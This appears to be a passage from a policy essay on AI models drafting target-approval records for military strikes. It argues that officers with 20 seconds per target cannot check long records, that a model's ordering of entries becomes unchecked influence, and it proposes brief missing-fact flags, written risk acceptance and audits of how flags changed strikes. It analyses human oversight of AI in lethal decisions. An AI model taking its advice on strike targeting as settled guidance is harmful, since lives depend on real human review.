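At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 300-word record takes 75 seconds to read. Reading 1,000 of them would take almost 21 hours, not counting time to watch video or question sources. An officer with 20 seconds for each target would read about 80 words. The facts that matter may come after that, and a longer record could make the approval look more careful than it was.

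Dated sources and the case against the strike both make this worse because they add text. A model could help by putting the two or three most important entries first, but the choice of those entries then becomes the most influential part of the draft, and nobody with 20 seconds can check it. The flag for missing facts adds less reading because it can be very short. A commander can read "Three children here yesterday, whereabouts unknown" in a few seconds and know what to ask. An audit adds nothing to read before a strike, although somebody has to read its results later.

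None of the designs gives a lawyer more time or the authority to refuse. A force could give the flag more effect by holding the strike until a named officer either finds the missing fact or accepts the risk in writing. Officers under pressure might accept the risk every time, so the force should count how many flags led staff to delay, change or cancel a strike. If thousands of flags never changed a strike, either the model is flagging trivial gaps or nobody is acting on the serious ones, and an auditor could read a sample to find out which.
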